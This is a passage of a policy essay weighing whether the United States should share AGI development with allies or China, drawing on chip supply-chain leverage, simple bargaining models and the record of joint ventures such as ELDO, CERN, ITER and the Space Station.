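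Belfield points out that American companies design the leading chips and run the largest data centres, but depend on allied countries for the steps in between. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Members could promise to supply the project first or refuse to sell the best chips to anyone else. With guaranteed orders, ASML and TSMC might build more capacity. However, American companies are already among TSMC's largest customers, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments joined American restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China, without getting any share in American AI.

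Forethought argues that pooling members' resources would put the project further ahead of its competitors, so members could pause to check a dangerous model without being overtaken. This seems to be the best argument for the United States to join, because neither private investors nor existing alliances give it that freedom. An American company that pauses alone may lose its place to another. But the United States could also end the race among its own companies without allies, by merging them into a national project. Allies would then add to the lead only what their money, chips and researchers added to that project.

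Forethought also wants an international project because other countries would limit any one government's power over AGI, making an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. Many Americans might welcome those limits, but a president would have less reason to, since the limits would apply mainly to him.

### What could allies threaten?

Allies could also penalize the United States for refusing. Forethought suggests they form a coalition before approaching Washington. Together they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it, or supply China instead. Forethought thinks these threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions under the plan.

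Belfield writes that if the United States excluded its allies, they could build their own project with chips from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Every chip that went to this project would be one fewer for the American project, reducing the American lead over China.

Belfield doubts that the allies would go through with such a threat, since those in East Asia depend on the United States to defend them against China. The United States could also retaliate more directly by withholding the California-made light sources that ASML's most advanced machines use.

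An embargo would also take effect slowly. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 5 a month. If its allies cut off its supply of new chips, it would have about 5 per cent less computing power than it expected after one month and 37.5 per cent less after a year. Withholding the machines that make chips would take even longer, since factories would keep using the machines they already had. Forethought expects governments to make extreme threats only once they believe AGI is close, but by then an embargo might come too late to affect its development. The allies would have more leverage years earlier, but they would probably be less willing to use it then.

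Sharing would have drawbacks for the United States. Spies would have more people and sites to approach, and the project would have to consult more governments before each step. Forethought lists weaker security among the risks, along with falling behind competitors because of bureaucracy. Belfield ranks an allied project below a national one on security and below both national and private ones on feasibility, but first on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse.

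### How the lead changes the bargain

These drawbacks matter more to a country with a long lead. Suppose the United States is 7 months ahead of China, and that in a joint project its allies' resources would add 4 months to that lead and joint decision-making would subtract 2. The project would be 9 months ahead. If it also brings an extra chance, q, of a theft that cuts the lead to 2 months, the expected lead is 9 − 7q months, which is longer than 7 months as long as q is below about 29 per cent.

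If the United States begins 24 months ahead and everything else stays the same, its expected lead after joining is 26 − 24q months, so it should join only if q is below about 8 per cent. A leader that far ahead would probably demand stricter security and fewer partners. A country only slightly ahead could accept more risk, but its allies would have less reason to make concessions because they could wait a few months for an open model.

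The leader also has to guess how long its lead will last. If it expects others to catch up, it should make a deal early, while its partners still need it. The United States got a voting majority in Intelsat when Europe could not launch its own satellites. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, the lead may grow, and Washington would get better terms by waiting. Its allies should then press for an early agreement.

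Forethought considers two possible futures. In the first, American leaders see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Forethought thinks the first is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely in the second because the United States would give up more for larger gains. This may be wrong, because the gains from building AGI alone would also be larger, and a president who expected an intelligence explosion might be even less willing to share AGI.

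China's membership would change the bargain more than anything else. The following scores on an invented index of AI capability show why:

| Project | United States | Allies | China | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| United States and allies | 180 | 130 | 120 | 60 |
| United States, allies and China | 190 | 140 | 180 | 10 |

The United States' own score is highest if China joins. But suppose it also puts a weight of k on any change in its lead over China. The allied project is then worth 30 + 30k to the United States and the project with China is worth 40 − 20k, so it prefers to include China only if k is below 0.2. The project with China might be worth more if it ended a dangerous race. If that added 15 to its value for the United States, the threshold for k would rise to 0.5.

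Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage. Forethought would invite China to join later, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would refuse. If China stayed out and stopped training frontier models, it would get a small share of the equity, cheap but restricted access, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China would have to trust that commitment after its rivals had become much stronger, when, as in Powell's model, promises are hardest to rely on.

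### Terms that suit the leader

Forethought says its plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". That prospect might persuade an American president to sign, but a German or Japanese official would fear it. Reducing the American share of the vote or moving more of the data centres abroad would reassure the other members but make the United States more likely to stay out.

Forethought answers that the allies would be worse off with no deal, and at worst could lose all their power. They might well sign for this reason, but they would still have reason to fear the United States afterwards. A government in that position would probably keep some of its best researchers at home and fund its own laboratory, as seven European states are already doing with EFAI. The more it held back, the less the United States would gain from having it as a partner.

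Smaller steps might help both sides. Under Baruch's plan and Gromyko's, one side had to give up a great deal before it could see whether the other would keep its word. Allies could instead trade a year's supply of chip-making equipment for a year's guaranteed computing time, and then decide whether to continue. If each side's whole contribution is worth 10 and they exchange it in ten equal steps, whoever goes first can lose only 1 to a partner that stops. This works for things that members can stop supplying, such as equipment, computing time and access for testers, but not for model weights or know-how, which nobody can take back. The United States could also still stop once it no longer needed the equipment. Similarly, Washington can give Britain access to unreleased models at little risk because it can withdraw that access at any time, so Britain cannot count on keeping it.

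## Why do some joint ventures last while others break up?

Any agreement that Washington and its allies signed would have to survive cost overruns, changes of government and perhaps a war. Six conditions might explain why some earlier ventures survived such problems and others did not: how directly the output gives military or commercial advantage, whether a member has a strong exit option, whether members can divide the leadership, whether they depend on each other's parts, whether an outside rival unites them, and whether side payments can settle their disputes.

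### ELDO

In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak nuclear missile, then offered it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. Seven countries formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which officially began in 1964. According to Badenoch's *Europa 2 as collection of national projects*, France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite, while Belgium and the Netherlands handled ground control and telemetry. Australia provided the first launch site.

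ELDO's members had different reasons for joining. According to Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to prove that Britain would be a good member of the Common Market. President de Gaulle wanted British rocket technology, some of it developed with American help, for France's nuclear missiles. Germany wanted to return to rocketry. Because the work had military and commercial value, each government placed the contracts for its own stage and decided how much to tell the others. ELDO's secretariat had little power over the governments.

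An eyewitness recalled that the stages of the Europa 2 rocket arrived separately at the launch base in 1971, each with a national team that had written its own monitoring software. The rocket flew only once. According to *Europa 2*, by the French space agency CNES, the engines shut down after 150 seconds because of a fault in the unit that measured the rocket's motion.

Money had caused trouble much earlier. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, describe how the cost of a £70 million programme grew to about £225 million by July 1966, partly because the members had added to the programme. Britain was paying almost 39 per cent. Britain's rocket, Blue Streak, already worked, so most of what Britain still owed would go towards developing the French and German stages. De Gaulle had also vetoed Britain's entry to the Common Market in 1963. When Britain threatened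 to leave the programme in 1966, the Dutch minister complained that it was doing so just when its own rocket was ready.

The other members kept Britain in the project by cutting its share of the costs to 27 per cent from 1967. At most $331 million remained to be spent, so the cut saved Britain up to $39 million. Italy agreed to pay more in return for the lead on a new upper stage, and France got the operational launch base moved to French Guiana. Governments also agreed that each member's firms should receive contracts worth at least 80 per cent of what that member paid. A British minister told Parliament that the aim was 100 per cent, less administrative costs (Hansard, 1966).

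These concessions kept Britain committed for less than two years. The French stage failed twice in 1967, and a working group then estimated the total cost at $710–770 million, above the $626 million ceiling. Britain refused to pay more than the ceiling, arguing that the rocket would cost more than American ones and had no worthwhile market. It expected this to save about £10 million a year after 1971 (Hansard 1968). France and Germany abandoned Europa 2 in April 1973.

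All six of ELDO's European members also belonged to the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which successfully launched scientific satellites in the same years. ESRO's managers controlled a central budget and chose the contractors, so general mistrust among these governments can't explain why ELDO failed. Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but stayed out of ELDO because they thought rocket work would compromise their neutrality. The military value of rockets probably explains part of ELDO's failure, because it gave each government a reason to keep control of its stage. But a heavy rocket was also harder to build than a small satellite, and Blue Streak was so far advanced that handing it to a new central office would have made little sense regardless of its military value.

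European governments organised their next rocket differently. Under deals made in 1971 and 1973, each government chose which programmes to pay for, and the one keenest on a programme paid the most and led it. France led the Ariane rocket, while Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle. One country was therefore responsible for the whole of each project.

### CERN

CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Schukraft (2004), in *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, explains that physicists form a team around each experiment and that everyone on the team has full access to its data. Building the ALICE experiment cost about 150 million Swiss francs. India contributed 3 million, and Cuba, which had four scientists on the team, contributed 45,000. Scientists from both countries have the same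 access to the data, and no country can use a discovery about the early universe to threaten the others.

These rules helped CERN work with Soviet scientists through the Cold War, but they did not prevent a break with Russia. Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member state, and the CERN Council suspended that status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023 the Council decided to let Russia's five-year cooperation agreement end the following November, though Russian scientists could stay if they worked for institutes outside Russia (CERN (2023)). Chemistry World reported that roughly 500 scientists would lose access. About 90 had found posts in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

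CERN could afford the break. It had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running experiments and 50 million, spread over time, for upgrades. Its annual budget was already about a billion francs in 2004.

The Council gave the war as its reason, so this was mainly a protest rather than a case of relative-gains fear. Some of that fear did appear in the argument over the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international body that gets almost 80 per cent of its budget from Russia. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, objected that the joint institute collaborated with Russian institutes sanctioned for obtaining military supplies. CERN kept its agreement with the joint institute but allowed no new joint projects or participants. The physicist Sasha Glazov, who is from the town where the joint institute is based, worried that young Russians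 shut out of CERN might use their skills for military work instead.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by supplying components instead of cash. Every member wanted its own industry to learn the technology, so they divided the work even on single components. Six members made superconductor for the same set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea each made sections of the vacuum vessel.

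When sections of the vessel reached France, engineers found that some edges were too uneven to weld as planned. They also found cracks in cooling pipes on the thermal shields. Repairs took years. In 2006 the members hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016, but the 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic slowed the factories, but the division of work also contributed to the delay. ITER's central management, like ELDO's, had limited power over the national agencies that placed the contracts.

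ITER has nevertheless kept all seven members. A nine-metre ring magnet that Russia shipped after invading Ukraine reached France in early 2023. Members have stayed partly because commercial fusion has seemed too distant for anyone to fear a partner's lead in it. The treaty also prevented them from leaving for the first ten years and obliges any that leave later to keep paying their share of construction. Side payments helped too. In 2005 Japan gave up its bid to host the reactor in return for about a fifth of the staff posts, extra contracts, and research facilities in Japan partly paid for by Europe.

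The United States left the ITER fusion project at the design stage in the late 1990s and returned only in 2003. China is now building its own, smaller fusion reactor, and private companies are trying to reach commercial fusion first. ITER's members may guard their knowledge more closely if any of these efforts looks likely to succeed.

### The Space Station after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian and American astronauts were aboard the International Space Station together. Russian engines and cargo ships kept the station in orbit, while the American side supplied much of the electricity and the gyroscopes that held it steady. The head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on Europe or America if cooperation ended. But in July 2022 the two agencies agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft, so that both would still have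 someone aboard if either side's spacecraft had to stop flying. Russia announced that month that it would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it committed to staying until 2028.

Europe's other space projects with Russia broke up even though Europe depended on Russian hardware. The European Space Agency was relying on a Russian rocket and landing platform for a Mars rover that it planned to launch in September 2022, but it ended the partnership and postponed the mission to 2028. Russia stopped launching its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana, which left European satellites without a launcher. The partners could bear these losses because they meant delay. On the station, both sides had crews in orbit and would have lost a working laboratory if they had stopped cooperating.

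The United States has since made itself less dependent. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life.

### Comparing the conditions

| Venture | Military or commercial value | Exit option | Leadership | Need for partners' parts | Outside rival | Side payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
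| ELDO | High | Strong for Britain | Split by stage | High | United States | Yes | Closed |
| CERN | Low | Weak | Central | Low | United States, in physics | Few needed | Lasted, without Russia |
| ITER | Low so far | Weak, but growing | Split by component | High | None | Yes | Lasted, very late |
| Space Station | Low | Weak | Split by segment | High | None | Yes | Lasted |
| France's joint fighter projects | High | Strong for France | Disputed | Low | Weak | Few | Broke up |
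| Intelsat | High | Strong for the United States | American | High | Soviet Union | Yes | Lasted |

Differences in members' exit options best fit the pattern of which ventures lasted and which broke up. Britain could buy American rockets, and France could build its own fighter. Among the four ventures that lasted, only Intelsat had a member that could easily have done without the others, and that member had a majority of the votes. However, a strong exit option can result from trouble as well as cause it. Dassault built its own demonstrator during the fighter talks, presumably because it already doubted they would succeed.

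High military or commercial value seems to make joint ventures more likely to break up, though Intelsat had such value and lasted. ELDO and ESRO are better evidence of this than the table, because the same governments behaved very differently over rockets than over scientific satellites.

ELDO, the European rocket programme, broke up even though its members needed each other's parts. Until the whole rocket worked, they had little to lose by stopping, and each could delay the rest. The International Space Station was already working when its members fell out, so they had more to lose by leaving.

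An outside rival does not reliably hold a joint venture together. Krige and Russo think American competition was perhaps the main reason European governments kept looking for a compromise on space, but ELDO faced the same competition throughout its decline. France saw American dominance as a reason to build a European rocket, while Britain saw the United States as a cheap supplier.

Side payments, such as a smaller share of the bill, kept Britain in ELDO for a time, but it still thought the rocket was obsolete. Dividing the leadership reassured members of ELDO and ITER but caused serious technical problems. Auditors found the same pattern in the Eurofighter project, where dividing the work kept four governments together but helped make the aircraft late.

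Six ventures are too few to establish any of this. If coin tosses decided each venture's rating on a condition, that condition would still fit at least five of the six outcomes, as exit options do, about 11 per cent of the time. With six conditions, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about 50 per cent. The real ratings are also open to bias, because anyone who assigns them already knows how each venture ended. And these ventures are well known partly because they succeeded or failed spectacularly.

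Comparing joint ventures that lasted with those that broke up leaves out the ones governments never started. Suppose governments consider 50 projects with military value and 50 without. They start 4 of the first group and 40 of the second, and half of the started projects in each group survive. A historian who compared only the started projects would conclude that military value made no difference, even though it had kept most of the first group from starting. In one real case, the United States decided in the early 1970s against building a "space tug", a vehicle for moving satellites between orbits, with Europe. In another, Congress has since 2011 largely barred NASA from working directly with China, which has built its own space station.

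### Scoring a joint frontier project

A rough way to score a joint AI project is to add 1 point for each condition that should help it last, subtract 1 for each that should hurt it, and count 0 where the effect is mixed.

| Condition | Allies only | With China inside |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from military and commercial advantage | −1 | −1 |
| Weak exit options | −1 (American companies could carry on alone) | −1 (so could Chinese ones) |
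| Leadership that members can divide | 0 (the United States would lead, with some vetoes) | −1 (neither power would follow the other) |
| Need for each other's parts | 1 (chips and the machines that make them) | 0 (China is building its own supply chain) |
| An outside rival | 1 (China) | −1 (none) |
| Useful side payments | 1 | 0 (money can't replace lost security) |
| Total | 1 | −4 |

The allied project's total depends on weighting every condition equally. It falls to 0 if exit options count double and to −1 if they count triple. The project's best feature is mutual dependence. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a few companies in different countries dominate several steps in making AI chips. But this dependence could shrink, as it has on the Space Station.

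Intelsat is a closer match for this project than CERN, despite the popular phrase "CERN for AI", because it produced something valuable and had a leading member that could have gone ahead alone. Intelsat lasted, but on terms that gave that member most of the control for the first nine years.

The ITER fusion project shows that the United States, China and Russia will build advanced technology together when the reward is decades away and each can see what the others supply. But a frontier model could give its owner an advantage within weeks, and a member could copy it without the others knowing. China's membership would also remove the main outside threat that might persuade the other members to accept these risks.

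### National programmes as insurance

A country in a joint AI project would have good reasons to keep a national AI programme. The project might collapse, the host might seize the model, or the other members might cut the country off. A national programme would give the country a fallback and make its complaints harder to ignore.

Keeping national expertise as insurance against a joint project's failure worked for European rockets. France's space agency had kept its own engineers and learned from ELDO's mistakes in running a large project, so it could take charge of Ariane when ELDO failed. A national programme can also help a member contribute. Max Mayer, the official in charge of West Germany's space research, argued in the 1960s that Germany could not contribute effectively to ELDO and ESRO without one.

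National programmes that members keep as insurance can slowly take over from the joint one. In December 1966 Belgium's prime minister called for a single European communications satellite and found that France, Germany and Italy each had its own plans. All three assured him that these did not conflict with the joint effort. Krige and Russo report that national programmes, joint programmes and demands for a fair share of contracts together eventually led to duplication and too many factories. Europe ended up with two competing series of communications satellites, one Franco-German and one from the European Space Agency, to which France and Germany both still belonged.

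In a joint AI project, a national programme that one member keeps as insurance could also frighten the others. Suppose members A and B each have 100 units of computing power. Each keeps 10 units for its national programme, plus half a unit for every unit the other keeps. If A starts by keeping 10, B keeps 15, A then raises its share to 17.5, and they eventually settle at 20 each, which leaves 160 for the joint project. If each instead keeps an extra 0.8 of a unit for every unit the other keeps, they settle at 50 each and the project gets 100. At 0.9, both keep all their computing power and the project gets nothing, even though neither has left or broken a promise.

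Real members would probably hold back their best researchers as well. The joint project would then fall behind, giving everyone another reason to rely on national programmes. It would also lose one of its main safety advantages. If the project paused to examine a dangerous model, national teams could continue, and each government would worry about what the others achieved during the pause. A bigger national programme also makes it easier to leave, so members that invest heavily in one as insurance against a breakup probably make a breakup more likely.

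Members could try to let each country keep a team that can run and repair the existing model, as insurance against being cut off, but restrict the training of more capable successors, which would worry partners more. Sastry and colleagues argue that large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so members could cap each country's training and check compliance. The cap would need regular revision, because better methods would let a national programme do more with the same computing power. Each government would know how far its own methods had improved but would have to guess about the others'.
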